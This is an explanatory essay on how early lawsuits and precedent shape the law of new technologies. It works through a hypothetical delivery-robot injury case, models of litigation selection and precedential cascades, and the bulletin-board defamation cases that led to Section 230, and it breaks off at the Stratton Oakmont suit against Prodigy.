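# How the first court cases shape the law of new technologies, and what lawsuits could do for AI safety

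## What is a test case, and how does one ruling come to govern later disputes?

A test case is a lawsuit, planned or not, that gives a court its first chance to say how the law applies to something new, such as a machine, a business practice or a kind of harm that no legislature had in mind. In the United States, England and other common law countries, judges must often follow earlier decisions, called precedents, so the outcome can matter a great deal to people who had no part in the suit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, later courts follow a precedent because the earlier court decided that way, even if they think the decision was a mistake. Contract law and the law of civil injuries rest largely on such decisions rather than on a founding statute. So when a new machine hurts somebody, the first judge to hear the claim usually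 works from cases about older things.

In a hypothetical case, a delivery robot stops on a sidewalk, reverses without warning and knocks down a pedestrian, Ellen Marsh, who breaks her hip. Software was steering the robot, and an employee watching by video from another city did not intervene. Marsh sues the company that built and runs the robot for product liability and negligence. Under product liability law, makers and sellers are liable for injuries caused by defective products, even if they were careful. To prove negligence, Marsh must show that the company owed her a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming her) and breached it. The company argues that its driving software is a service and that product liability does not cover services. No court in the state has ruled on this question.

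People have already sued over injuries involving delivery robots. In July 2026 FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026) reported that Trudy Perez, a parking attendant at Arizona State University, had sued the robot maker Starship Technologies for product liability and negligence, alleging that a robot backed into her in 2023. Two months earlier, News 12's *New Jersey cyclist sues after delivery robot ‘hit-and-run’* (2026) had covered a suit by a Jersey City man with a broken shoulder and a head injury, whose lawyer said this might be the first reported serious injury from a delivery robot. Perez's alleged injury is older and her suit became news later, but neither date matters much for the law compared with which dispute first produces a ruling that other judges have to follow.

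### Which courts bind which

American court systems usually have three levels. A trial court hears the evidence and decides the case, an appeal court checks that decision for legal error, and a top court reviews the appeal courts' decisions. The federal system has 94 district (trial) courts, 12 regional courts of appeals (the "circuits") and the Supreme Court (Wayne, Painter and Mayer 2025, *Which Court Is Binding?*). Each state has its own system.

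A court must follow the rulings of the courts above it that cover its territory. Any other ruling is at most persuasive, meaning a judge may adopt its reasoning but does not have to. A federal trial judge in Ohio must follow the Sixth Circuit but need not follow the Fourth. The circuits do not bind each other, so one question can have different answers in neighboring states for years. Within a circuit, a panel of three judges hears most appeals. According to Judge Toby Heytens of the Fourth Circuit, a panel's published decision binds later panels and the trial courts below until the full court or the Supreme Court displaces it.

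Injury claims like Marsh's arise under state law, on which the state's own top court has the last word. But if the robot company is from another state, it can often move the suit to federal court, where the judge will apply state law as best they can determine it. That federal ruling does not bind state judges, even if it is widely reported.

Courts in continental Europe officially work differently. French courts, for example, are supposed to apply the law and not make it, so a judgment must rest on an article of the code and does not mention earlier cases. In practice, French lawyers routinely cite earlier rulings to judges, and a vast body of cases has filled out the five short articles behind the country's law of civil wrongs.

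### What part of a ruling counts

The only part of a ruling that binds later courts is its holding, the part the court needed in order to decide the case. Lawyers call the remaining remarks dicta, and later courts may disregard them. In *U.S. Bancorp Mortgage Co. v. Bonner Mall Partnership* (1994), for example, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to follow a passage in one of its own opinions from 1950 because the result in that earlier case had not depended on it.

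Lawyers can disagree about what a court "needed." *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent* (2023) finds four tests for this in the Supreme Court's recent opinions alone. If the top court of Marsh's state rules in her favor, the narrowest test would limit the holding to the point that these facts lead to this result, so it would cover little beyond sidewalk robots that are backing up. Under the widest test, the holding would include every proposition in the reasoning that led to the result, which could take in whatever the judges wrote about software.

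A famous Scottish case raises the same difficulty. A woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and the court held the manufacturer liable although she had no contract with it. The ruling could be read as covering beverages, things people consume, or any article that can injure someone if it is made carelessly. The reasoning in a judgment tends to favor one level of generality, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sometimes no precise answer is available. The ruling in Marsh's case could also be read narrowly or broadly. "Delivery robot", "self-driving machine" and "software that acts without a person" all describe what hit her, and the third description would extend the ruling to disputes that nobody in the courtroom had in mind.

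Later courts can also narrow a precedent by distinguishing it, which means declining to apply it because the facts of the new case differ in a way that matters. Even the lowest court may distinguish a decision of the highest. But the later court must keep all the elements of the earlier holding and add something to them, and its narrower rule must still produce the earlier result. Suppose the Marsh holding is that a company is liable, without proof of carelessness, when its software-driven machine injures a passer-by on a public walkway. In the next case, an employee took the controls by remote link just before the collision. The judge may rule that product liability stops where a human takes over, since nobody took over in Marsh's accident. The judge may not rule that it stops wherever an employee is watching, because an employee was watching in Marsh's case and she won.

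Philosophers of law ask why, if a precedent lays down a rule, a trial judge who has no authority to abolish that rule may still narrow it. One answer is that a precedent records how the reasons balanced on a particular set of facts. Later judges must accept that balance as correct but need not extend it to different facts. If that is right, a first case with unusual facts should constrain later courts less than its broad wording suggests. Past cases are a better guide than logic to whether courts treat it that way.

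Overruling goes further and strips a precedent of its force altogether. Only the court that made the precedent, or one above it, can do that, and disagreement alone is not supposed to be enough. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Kimble v. Marvel Entertainment, LLC* (2015) shows how reluctant a court can be to overrule itself. Half a century earlier, in *Brulotte v. Thys*, the Court had barred patent holders from collecting royalties for use of an invention after its patent expired. Scholars came to broadly agree that such royalties often help competition, and lower courts called the rule counterintuitive but had to keep applying it. When the justices reconsidered the rule in *Kimble*, they saw no error in the scholars' economic analysis. They kept the rule because it was easy to apply, people might have relied on it in writing contracts, and Congress had repeatedly declined to change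 it. Following precedent, the majority wrote, "means sticking to some wrong decisions." The Court is somewhat more willing to overrule its interpretations of the Constitution, which Congress cannot correct by passing an ordinary law (Murrill, 2018, *The Supreme Court's Overruling of Constitutional Precedent*).

### Why the stage of a case matters

Headlines about new technology often report that a judge has "let a lawsuit proceed". This usually means that the judge has refused a motion to dismiss, a defendant's early request to end a case on the ground that the claim fails even if the alleged facts are true. If Marsh's judge refuses one, the judge has decided that she might win if she can prove her account, but nobody has yet examined the robot.

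The refusal also binds no other court. In a footnote to *Camreta v. Greene* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court quoted a standard treatise's rule that a federal trial judge's decision is not binding precedent in another district, in the same district, "or even upon the same judge in a different case." Appeal courts have applied this rule to rulings on motions to dismiss. *Because Someone Said So, That's Why* (2015), a commentary by the law firm Robins Kaplan, collects those decisions. Still, the company must now hand over documents and prepare for trial, and other judges with robot cases may find the reasoning useful.

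Granting the motion can matter far more, because Marsh could then appeal. If the appeal court agreed that driving software is not a product, every trial court beneath it would have to follow that ruling, even though no witness had yet explained how a delivery robot works.

Suppose instead that the case goes to trial and a jury finds that a rear sensor was faulty. That finding settles what happened to Marsh but sets no precedent, because a precedent arises only when a court resolves a dispute about what the law is, and most cases involve no such dispute. The legal question returns when the company appeals the final judgment, now with a full record of evidence, and a published ruling on that appeal would do much to settle the law for later cases.

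The parties may also settle. If they do so before any ruling, the company pays Marsh, and the next injured pedestrian has no precedent from the case to rely on. If they settle after a ruling, the ruling ordinarily stands. In *Bonner Mall*, a fight over a bankrupt Idaho shopping mall, the two sides settled once the case had reached the Supreme Court, and the losing side asked the justices to erase the appeal court's decision. They unanimously refused, because a party that gives up its appeal by choice must ordinarily live with the ruling, and because precedents are valuable to everyone, not just the litigants. Public Justice's *US Bancorp. Mortgage Company v. Bonner Mall Partnership* gives the group's view of the background. Public Justice had filed an amicus brief (a written argument from someone who is not a party), objecting that routine erasure let wealthy, frequent litigants buy and destroy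 decisions they disliked. The justices are more willing to erase a ruling when the dispute ends by accident. In *Camreta*, they erased a ruling on police interviews of children at school because the girl in the case had grown up and moved to Florida, which ended the dispute before the officials could have the ruling reviewed.

### Three channels

An early case shapes later law most directly through binding precedent, the only one of the three ways that needs a ruling from an appeal court. The other two can start from a trial judge's opinion, or even a complaint that made the news.

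A legislature may pass a statute in response to a ruling. Judges expect this. The majority in *Kimble* described the Court's readings of statutes as "balls tossed into Congress's court". A statute that undoes or replaces the rule in a decision is called a statutory override. Congress passed Section 230, the 1996 law that bars courts from treating online services as the publisher of what others post, in response to a trial-court ruling that bound no other court. Such a statute spreads the influence of the original dispute because lawmakers draft it with the facts of that dispute in mind. If Marsh's verdict alarmed her state's robot industry, the legislature might cap damages for all "personal delivery devices", and the cap would cover machines quite unlike the one that hit her.

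Later courts may also borrow an analogy or a label. Analogies are not binding, but they give a judge somewhere to start with a new object. They depend on the question at hand: a knife resembles a gun if the issue is weapons and a teaspoon if the issue is cutlery. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge on Massachusetts's top court, tells of a Vermont justice of the peace who heard one farmer's suit against another over a broken churn, found nothing about churns in the statutes, and gave judgment for the defendant. Holmes was mocking lawyers who cannot see the general rule behind a particular thing. The more common mistake is to settle on a familiar category too quickly. According to the 2020 news item *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as pedestrians*, state laws class sidewalk robots as pedestrians, and Pennsylvania allows them to weigh 550 pounds and travel at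 12 miles an hour. Perez's suit in Arizona instead treats the robot as something that must yield to pedestrians, alleging that it broke traffic law by failing to do so. Whichever label an early opinion adopts will bring existing rules with it.

Some theory supports the idea that the order of cases matters. *Precedent and Doctrine in a Complicated World* (Callander and Clark, 2017) models a higher court that can learn the right answer for a set of facts only by hearing a case with those facts, while lower courts reason by analogy from the cases it has heard. In the model, the law depends on which cases were heard and in what order, and it only grows more complicated over time. The model leaves out conflicts of interest and disagreements among judges, so these results come only from the courts' limited knowledge of the right answers. The argument is mathematical and does not measure how large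 the effect is in any real field of law.

### What would count as lock-in

Lock-in occurs when a rule persists because it came first, even though the facts or reasons that produced it have gone. Holmes complained of rules that survive "from blind imitation of the past" after their grounds have vanished. The term comes from economics, where it has often been overused. *Path Dependence* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1998) points out that many choices persist harmlessly, that others look regrettable only with knowledge nobody had at the time, and that showing a bad outcome could happen does not show that it did. This warning applies especially to law, because precedent makes some persistence automatic.

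A claim of lock-in requires showing that the rule persists, that the original reason for it has gone, and that a different first case would plausibly have produced a different rule. The last is the hardest to show. The best evidence for it is a comparison, such as one with a court elsewhere that decided the same question on different facts and reached a different answer.

Holmes's own example holds up fairly well. Early English law treated a bond as inseparable from its parchment, so a creditor could not enforce a bond that had been altered. About a century before Holmes wrote, the judge Lord Kenyon said he saw no reason why other contracts should differ. The case concerned a promissory note, where the old idea still made sense, but his reasoning was general, and courts soon extended the rule to written contracts of every kind, even though the original reason for it no longer applied. Kenyon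 might have reasoned differently about an ordinary contract, though that is a guess.

The hop-picker rule is a weaker example. It has persisted, but the justices in *Kimble* held that its basis in the patent statute was intact, and nobody has shown that a different first licensing dispute would have come out differently. The rule is better evidence of why rules are hard to remove. John Bell's *Path Dependence and Legal Development* argues that the scope for changing a rule depends on how many other parts of the law rest on it. The *Kimble* majority gave a similar reason when it worried that overturning the rule would put related precedents in doubt.

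In a hypothetical example of lock-in, the top court in Marsh's state rejects product liability in her case because an employee was watching the robot and could have stopped it, so negligence law seemed to offer enough protection. Ten years later, the companies no longer have employees watch the robots. Judges could distinguish her case on that ground, but they keep citing it as authority that delivery robots fall outside product liability. In a neighboring state, the first robot to injure anyone had no one watching it, and the court held its maker liable for the defect.

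## Why are the first lawsuits over a new technology unrepresentative, and why do their rulings last?

Very few of the things that go wrong with a new machine reach an appeal court. Before a court can rule, someone has to decide to sue, a lawyer has to take the case, and the two sides have to fail to settle. Each step removes some kinds of dispute more than others, so the cases that remain are not a fair sample.

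### Which disputes reach a ruling

*The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1982) uses the standard account of settlement, in which each side estimates the plaintiff's chances at trial and goes to court only if it expects to do better there than by settling. Suppose Ellen Marsh, the pedestrian in the hypothetical robot case, claims $200,000, and a trial would cost each side $30,000. If she puts her chances at 60 percent, she expects a trial to leave her with $90,000 after costs. If the company puts her chances at 50 percent, it expects to pay $130,000 including costs. Both sides expect to do better with any settlement between those figures, so they settle.

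Now suppose she puts her chances at 90 percent and the company puts them at 30 percent. She will not take less than $150,000, the company will not pay more than $90,000, and they go to trial. In general, a trial happens when the gap between the two estimates, multiplied by the sum at stake, is larger than what the parties would save by settling. When the facts plainly favor one side, the estimates are usually close together. They are most likely to differ when the facts fall near the legal line between winning and losing, so most trials come from those cases.

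Priest and Klein are best known for predicting that plaintiffs would tend to win about half of the cases that go to trial. Lee and Klerman (2016) examined the mathematics of this prediction in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, and Klerman and Lee (2025) concluded in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* that most other models of litigation do not support it. But nearly all the models support Priest and Klein's more basic point that litigated disputes are not a random sample, because some cases are likelier to settle than others. A large body of evidence also confirms this point.

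Uncertainty about how the law applies to a new technology can reduce the number of lawsuits while making those that are filed more likely to go to trial. Once a suit is filed, the two sides' estimates of the outcome should be further apart than usual, which makes a settlement harder to reach. But Graham (2012), in *Of Frightened Horses and Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that an invention may go for a long time with hardly any lawsuits, because injured people and their lawyers do not know whether they have a claim or could win it. American injury lawyers usually get paid only if the client wins, so a claim with no clear legal basis is a poor investment, and many such claims are dropped before settlement talks can begin. The few that survive are likely to involve terrible injuries, or a plaintiff or lawyer with a reason for suing besides the money.

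Graham's article examines how tort law, the law of civil injuries, absorbed cars, airplanes, radio and television, and Tasers, and it identifies five recurring themes. Early claims are scarce. The first batch of cases may be unlike the later ones and still produce rules that last surprisingly long. Judges may classify an invention by what it looks like, and such analogies age badly. An invention's unreasonable risks can be hard to separate from the benefits people expect of it. And early adopters tend to have claims that are harder to identify and win than those of the mainstream customers who come later.

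Whether people chose to take a risk affects who sues first. Someone who buys an experimental machine usually knows that it is experimental, and a court may hold that against them, but a bystander made no such choice. The parking attendant in Arizona and the cyclist in New Jersey who sued over delivery robots were both bystanders. The frightened horses in Graham's title belong to the early years of motoring, when cars were dangerous partly because of how horses might react to them. That danger disappeared as horses left the roads. Histories like these show that first cases can be unusual, but not how often, because nobody has counted the inventions whose first cases were ordinary.

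Marsh's calculations included only her $200,000, but the company usually has more at stake. Marc Galanter's 1974 article *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* distinguishes repeat players, who are often in court and care about future rules, from one-shotters, who are there once and care about their own result. According to *Do the Haves Still Come Out Ahead*, repeat players can "play for rules" and may quietly settle the cases in which they expect a bad verdict or a bad rule.

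Suppose the company expects that losing to Marsh would cost it another $500,000 in later claims. At even odds, a trial now costs it $380,000 on average. Paying her everything she asked for would cost less, so the case settles and no court rules. Another pedestrian walked into a robot while looking at a phone. The company thinks this plaintiff has a 5 percent chance of winning, so it will pay no more than $65,000. The plaintiff is sure the chance is 60 percent and wants at least $90,000. Because they can't agree on a settlement, this case goes to court, and the first ruling on delivery robots will involve a pedestrian who wasn't looking.

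Repeat players do not always settle their bad cases, however. Galanter's argument allows that a company may fight a case a one-shotter would settle, because giving in too easily raises the demands in the next one. *The Two Motifs of Why the Haves Come Out Ahead* reports that a large body of research has found repeat players to be relatively successful in court. Much of that research treats organizations as repeat players and individuals as one-shotters. But organizations usually have more money and better lawyers too, so their winning more often doesn't show that they choose which cases reach a ruling. *A Classic at 25* went further, concluding that nobody had yet shown repeat playing to be important to litigation. Settlements are often confidential, which makes it hard to test whether repeat players shape the rules by choosing which cases to settle.

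### How the facts of one case distort a rule

Selection would do less harm if judges could recognize unusual cases, but Schauer's *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006) argues that they often can't. Lawyers have traditionally thought it an advantage for courts to make law while settling real disputes, and Holmes praised the common law for starting with the dispute and working out the principle later. On this view, a judge can see what a rule would do to the people in court, while a legislator has to guess. Judges often use the same argument to defend the U.S. Constitution's rule that federal courts may hear only actual "cases" and "controversies".

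Schauer objects that a judge making a rule for many future disputes has to estimate what they will be like, but knows one of them in great detail and the rest hardly at all. Psychologists have found that people judge how common something is partly by how easily an example comes to mind, which they call the availability heuristic. Someone buying insurance a week after a hurricane will overestimate the chance of another. Similarly, a judge who has spent months on one accident is likely to think it typical. The judge also wants a fair result for the person who was hurt, and may choose whatever rule achieves it most directly.

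Holmes warned that "great cases like hard cases make bad law", but he thought of them as exceptions. Schauer thinks ordinary cases make bad law too. A court can do so without announcing a sweeping rule, because any reason it gives is broader than the decision it supports, and lawyers treat reasons as law. Schauer checked the 222 briefs filed in the U.S. Supreme Court in the last three months of 2004, and every one quoted an earlier decision of the Court.

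The evidence for this bias comes mostly from psychology experiments. Some psychologists think that whatever comes easily to mind is often a good guide, particularly for experienced people in their own field. Schauer argues that litigation makes it a worse guide than usual, because the incentives to sue and settle have already filtered the cases that judges see. His argument can be consistent with Callander and Clark's model, in which a court learns only from the cases it hears, because a case can teach a court a lot about its own facts and still mislead it about the facts of other cases. Alicia Solow-Niederman has since asked whether lawsuits over AI have the same problem.

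An appeal court is badly placed to find out whether a case is typical. It has no investigators to look into other disputes, and the parties have little reason to tell it about them. *The Trouble with Cases* (Schauer and Zeckhauser, 2010) notes an exception for unpopular litigants. For example, a Nazi group claiming free speech has good reason to point out that respectable dissidents would also benefit if it won. Amicus briefs add information, but it comes from people who want a particular result.

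Schauer and Zeckhauser argue that legislatures and agencies have the same problem as courts, because the events that get enough attention to change policy are usually unrepresentative too. *Hard Cases Make Bad Law?* (Shahshahani, 2021) gives the example of American gun control laws, which legislators have tailored to mass shootings in schools while doing nothing about more pervasive gun violence. If they are right, a statute that overrides a court ruling may replace a rule built around one unusual dispute with a rule built around another unusual event. Deliberately strict rules against rare disasters can still make sense, as Schauer and Zeckhauser accept, but it is a mistake to write a rule for a rare event in the belief that the event is common.

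Sherwin (2006), in *Judges as Rulemakers*, agrees with Schauer about the danger but thinks he is too severe on the common law. Judges have to read earlier decisions before writing their own, which shows them other sets of facts. A judge tempted to change a rule because it works badly in the case at hand will usually come across at least one case where it worked well.

Sherwin makes a similar defense of analogies. A judge looking for them has to compare many past disputes, which helps to counteract the influence of the present one. In one of Sherwin's examples, the owner of the ground above a cave and the owner of its entrance both claim the cave. Earlier cases gave minerals to the owner of the ground above, so the court gives that owner the cave as well. Sherwin thinks the likeness between caves and minerals proves nothing by itself, and that the result really rests on an unstated rule giving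 everything underground to the owner of the surface.

Sherwin acknowledges that the essay is an argument without data, that both habits carry old mistakes forward, and that they work only as long as judges keep them up without much thought. New technology adds another problem, because the earlier cases are all about older things. Marsh's judge might read about elevators, runaway horses and driverless trains and learn a good deal about how rules for dangerous things have worked, but nothing about what sidewalk robots will be doing in ten years. Sherwin's habits should therefore do more to stop a judge from discarding a sound old rule than to stop one from writing a poor new one.

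### When does a hard case make bad law?

Lawyers who say that hard cases make bad law mean different things by "hard", and Shahshahani's mathematical model separates three meanings. A case may involve a special hardship, meaning a striking fact that the legal rule can't take into account. It may be important, meaning the court cares a lot about who wins. Or it may be close, with facts near the line between winning and losing.

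*Garcia v. Google* is an example of hardship. Cindy Lee Garcia answered a casting call for an action film set in the Arabian desert. The finished film, *Innocence of the Muslims*, was an attack on the prophet Muhammad, with insults dubbed over her lines, and she began to receive death threats. She sued to make YouTube take down the trailer, claiming copyright in her brief performance. Copyright law treats whoever had artistic control of a film as its author, and the threats were irrelevant to that question. In 2014 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for her anyway. A larger panel of the same court reversed the decision the next year.

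In the model, a case is a point on a scale from 0 to 1, and the court's rule is a cutoff on that scale. Suppose the scale measures how much control a human had over the robot, and the maker is liable when control is below the cutoff. A second fact, such as how badly the injured person needs the money, also runs from 0 to 1, but the rule cannot depend on it. An ideal rule would make the maker pay whenever need was greater than control. A rule based only on control does best with a cutoff of 0.5, which gives the right result in three out of four cases if the facts are evenly spread.

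The court wants a good cutoff, and it also wants the right result for the people in front of it. Its satisfaction is

−|r − 0.5| + e

where r is the cutoff it chooses and e is the importance of the case. The court gets e only if the right side wins.

Suppose human control in Marsh's case was 0.6, because an employee was watching, and her need was 0.9. She loses under the best cutoff but would win under the ideal rule. The court can let her win by moving the cutoff to 0.6, since a case exactly on the line may go either way. This makes the rule worse by 0.1, so the court does it if e, the importance of the case, is greater than 0.1. In general, the court moves the cutoff when the best available rule gives the wrong result because of the fact it leaves out, and the importance of the case exceeds the distance between its facts and the best cutoff.

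Without a hidden hardship, the single court in this model never bends the rule, however important or close the case. With one, it bends the rule more often in important cases and in close ones, where a small shift is enough and does less damage. Had human control been 0.8, saving Marsh would have meant moving the cutoff by 0.3, and the court would do that only if e were greater than 0.3. If importance is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the model implies that the court bends the rule in about one case in six, by an eighth of the scale on average. Those figures follow from the model's assumptions and don't show how often real judges bend rules.

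The first accident involving a new machine probably matters more, in this sense, than the hundredth. Reporters cover it, the public has heard of no other victim, and the judges know that people are watching. By the hundredth collision, e is close to zero, and the model predicts that judges would pick the better cutoff if an earlier precedent did not bind them.

Appeals make things worse in one respect. Appeal courts largely have to accept the trial judge's findings of fact, so a trial judge can shade the facts to get a preferred result. The appeal court may then distort the legal rule to deter this, so even a case with no hidden hardship can make bad law.

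Sometimes, though, a rule should take account of the fact it leaves out. In the 1842 English case *Winterbottom v. Wright*, an injured coach driver sued the coach's supplier and lost because the two had no contract with each other. One of the judges regretted the hardship but said that such cases tended to introduce bad law. Courts later gave up the contract requirement, notably in *Donoghue v. Stevenson*, a Scottish case about a snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The driver's hardship had pointed to a flaw in the rule. Shahshahani accepts that courts can learn from hard cases as well as be distracted by them, but leaves the learning for a future version of the model. A judge may find it difficult to tell at the time which kind of case it is.

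Judges can sometimes help one person without changing the rule for everyone. They can decide the case in an unpublished opinion that sets no precedent, or later limit an awkward ruling to its own facts. Most top courts can decline to hear the case. Judges can also use equity, a set of flexible doctrines for situations where a strict rule would be unfair. Under one of them, laches, someone who waits unreasonably long to sue can lose even though the legal deadline has not passed. People usually defend equity as a kindness to individuals, but Shahshahani argues that it protects everyone else, because a judge without that option might redefine the deadline to save one sympathetic defendant. These methods have drawbacks. Heavy use of unpublished opinions lowers confidence in the courts, dubious distinctions between cases also distort the law, and judges can misuse flexible doctrines.

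Courts also depend on other people to bring them cases. Shahshahani adds a lawyer to the model who cares only about the rule and can pass up a case in the hope of a better one. If the lawyer can pass once, the law improves on average, however extreme the lawyer's preferences. The judge is tempted to sacrifice the rule for the person in court, but the lawyer isn't, and often picks cases that don't tempt the judge. In a simpler version, every case sets the cutoff at its own facts and the lawyer can pass many times. Lawyers whose favorite cutoff is within 0.25 of the best one still leave the law better than chance would. More extreme lawyers leave it worse once they can pass often enough.

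Shahshahani had campaigning lawyers in mind, such as those who fought school segregation. But a company that can afford to settle every dangerous case is choosing which cases courts decide in much the same way, and it can probably pass up cases more often than any campaigner. Its control is limited, because other companies face their own lawsuits and some plaintiffs refuse to settle.

Rules about who may sue also affect which cases courts decide. American courts have made the law on police searches mostly in cases where a defendant wants incriminating evidence thrown out, so a ruling for privacy may let a guilty person go. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that lawyers, human rights advocates and media organizations could not challenge a surveillance law because their fear of being watched was too speculative. Shahshahani points out that courts will still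 make law that affects those people, but in cases about accused criminals and terrorists.

### Why the rules last

The way lawsuits settle suggests that a poor rule can last because the people it hurts often won't challenge it. If a top court held that driving software is not a product, injured pedestrians and robot companies would both expect claims that treat it as one to fail. People would then settle for very little or not sue, and no appeal court would revisit the question. Schauer, quoted by Sherwin, notes that cases an earlier decision has made clear, "even if wrongly clear", are less likely to reach trial and appeal.

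In the 1970s several scholars, including the same George Priest, argued more hopefully that the common law tends toward efficient rules, partly because a wasteful rule costs its losers more, so they challenge it more often and courts get more chances to overturn it. Shahshahani, reviewing this work, says that some early versions relied on very strong assumptions and that later models reach more modestly optimistic conclusions. Which argument applies depends on how the losses are spread. A company that loses millions every year to a bad rule will keep challenging it, but if the rule costs a thousand pedestrians a few thousand dollars each, probably none of them will.

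Schauer also worries that courts will make the opposite mistake and change good rules too readily. A rule that works 99 percent of the time may be excellent, but the people it works for have no reason to go to court. The judges hear from the other 1 percent and conclude that the rule needs fixing. A top court can make this mistake, but lower courts have to follow the rule whether it is good or bad.

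Even if people did sue, a rule could still survive. Oona Hathaway's *Path Dependence in the Law* (2001) borrows three reasons from other fields. The first is increasing returns, an idea from economics. Each decision that follows a rule makes it more expensive to switch, because people write contracts and buy insurance on the assumption that the rule will stay. The second, from evolutionary theory, is that law stays much the same for long periods and then changes abruptly, and even then the new law has to start from the old. The third is that when courts consider options one at a time, the order can decide the outcome, even if each choice was reasonable when they made it. If Marsh's court first asks whether a robot is like an elevator, it may never ask whether it is like an employee.

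Increasing returns can be a good reason to keep a rule. In *Kimble*, the Supreme Court kept an old rule partly because people might have relied on it in their contracts.

Rules can also spread and persist among courts that don't have to follow each other, such as the top courts of different states. A court with its own view of a question can see what other courts decided, and may reasonably conclude that they knew something it didn't. When people drop their own judgment for this reason, economists call it an information cascade. Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum model this among appeal courts in *Stampede to Judgment* (1999). In their model, later courts rely more on earlier rulings and less on their own information, and they can all end up on the wrong interpretation. Eric Talley, in *Precedential Cascades* (1999), doubts that real courts often meet the conditions for a cascade. Judges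 publish their reasons, so a later court can see whether an earlier one had good grounds.

### A worked illustration

Suppose the top courts of several states have to choose between two rules for delivery robots, one of which is better. A court that judges the arguments for itself picks the better rule with probability 0.7. The courts rule two at a time. If the two rulings agree, every later court follows them. If they conflict, the next two courts disregard them and judge the arguments for themselves.

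It makes sense for a third court to follow two that agree, even if its own reading of the law is different. If each court's reading has a 0.7 probability of being right, the third court's reading cancels out one of the earlier two. The other earlier reading remains, so the earlier courts are still right with probability 0.7.

The first two courts both choose the better rule with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both choose the worse one with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Otherwise they split and the process starts over. The worse rule therefore eventually wins with probability 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 16 percent. That is better than relying on a single court, which would choose the worse rule 30 percent of the time. But the process wastes information, because if eleven courts read the question independently and the majority won, the worse rule would win only about 8 percent of the time.

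Suppose the first two cases have misleading facts, so each of the first two courts has only a 40 percent chance of picking the better rule. Later courts are as good as before but don't account for the misleading facts. There is a 36 percent chance that the first two courts agree on the worse rule. There is a 48 percent chance that they split, after which the worse rule has its usual 16 percent chance of winning. Overall, the worse rule wins about 43 percent of the time. If the first ruling instead binds every later court, the worse rule wins whenever the first court picks it, which is 60 percent of the time.

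| | Two agreeing rulings settle it | The first ruling binds everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary first cases | 16% | 30% |
| Misleading first cases | 43% | 60% |

The chance rises from 16 to 43 percent only if later courts fail to allow for the odd facts of the earlier cases. If the third court recognized that the first two cases were odd and set those rulings aside, the chance would return to 16 percent. So it matters a great deal whether judges actually distinguish cases with unusual facts, as they are allowed to.

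The model omits several things that would make the worse rule less likely to last. Its courts don't write opinions, which are the basis of Talley's objection, and they can't take a middle position by distinguishing an earlier case. It also has no higher court or legislature to step in, which is how some early rulings have been overturned within a few years.

Other omissions make it too optimistic. It treats each court's mistakes as independent, but the same companies may hire the same lawyers to make the same arguments in every state, so an argument that misled one court would be likely to mislead the next. It also assumes that another case always comes along after a split, although a company trying to shape the law could settle the next ten. Finally, it assumes that one rule is better and stays better, even though the robots keep changing.

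## How did two rulings on bulletin boards lead to Section 230?

In that illustration, no legislature could override the courts. But Congress replaced a trial judge's early rule on online speech less than nine months after the judge announced it. Congress acted because two trial courts in New York had reached opposite results about companies in the same business.

In the early 1990s, Americans who wanted to talk with strangers by computer often subscribed to a service such as CompuServe or Prodigy and posted messages on its bulletin boards. If a message was defamatory, meaning that it was false and damaged someone's reputation, the injured person could sue whoever wrote it. It was less clear whether the company running the service was also liable. Defamation law generally treats anyone who repeats a libel as if they had written it, so a newspaper is liable as a publisher for the letters it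 prints. A bookstore or library is a distributor, liable only if it knew or had reason to know about the libel. The U.S. Supreme Court gave a constitutional reason for limiting distributors' liability in *Smith v. California* (1959), an obscenity case. If booksellers were liable for every book, they would stock only those they had inspected, and the public would have less to read.

### The newsletter on CompuServe

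*Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991) was the first decision to apply these rules to an online service. *Too Much Speech or Not Enough?*, a set of readings for a course on internet law, reprints long extracts from the opinion. CompuServe offered more than 150 forums and had hired an independent company, Cameron Communications, to run the one on journalism. Cameron contracted with Don Fitzpatrick Associates, which supplied a daily newsletter about broadcasting called Rumorville USA and accepted total responsibility for its contents. Fitzpatrick's firm loaded each issue into CompuServe's computers, where subscribers could read it immediately, and CompuServe had no opportunity to review it first.

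Robert Blanchard and his company, Cubby, developed a rival gossip service called Skuttlebut. They alleged that in April 1990 Rumorville had called Skuttlebut a "new start-up scam", suggested that people at Skuttlebut got Rumorville's stories "through some back door", and reported that an earlier employer had "bounced" Blanchard. They sued both CompuServe and Fitzpatrick.

Judge Peter Leisure, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, compared CompuServe to a library. CompuServe could refuse to carry a publication, but once it carried one it had little or no control over the contents, especially when an unrelated company managed the forum. Leisure therefore treated it as a distributor. Blanchard and Cubby offered no specific facts showing that CompuServe knew or should have known about the statements, so he granted CompuServe summary judgment, which ends a claim without a trial when the important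 facts are not in dispute.

The chain of contracts made this an easy case. Leisure did not have to decide whether a company that ran its own forum would be liable. He also did not have to decide about a company that left a post up after a complaint, because CompuServe maintained that nobody had complained before the suit. The forum was moderated, and Cameron's contract allowed it to review, edit and delete material according to standards that CompuServe set.

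Mike Godwin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wrote that the ruling did not bind courts elsewhere but might become a model for them because it came first. In EFF's *The CompuServe Case* (1992), Godwin applied the ruling's reasoning to services where users post freely, and added in parentheses that this excluded Prodigy.

### Money Talk

Prodigy, a joint venture of IBM and Sears, had about two million subscribers, who posted 60,000 messages a day. On October 23 and 25, 1994, an unidentified user of its financial board, Money Talk, accused the Long Island brokerage Stratton Oakmont and its president, Daniel Porush, of crimes related to a company's first sale of shares. The user called the sale "100% criminal fraud" and the firm a "cult of brokers who either lie for a living or get fired." Stratton sued Prodigy for $200 million.

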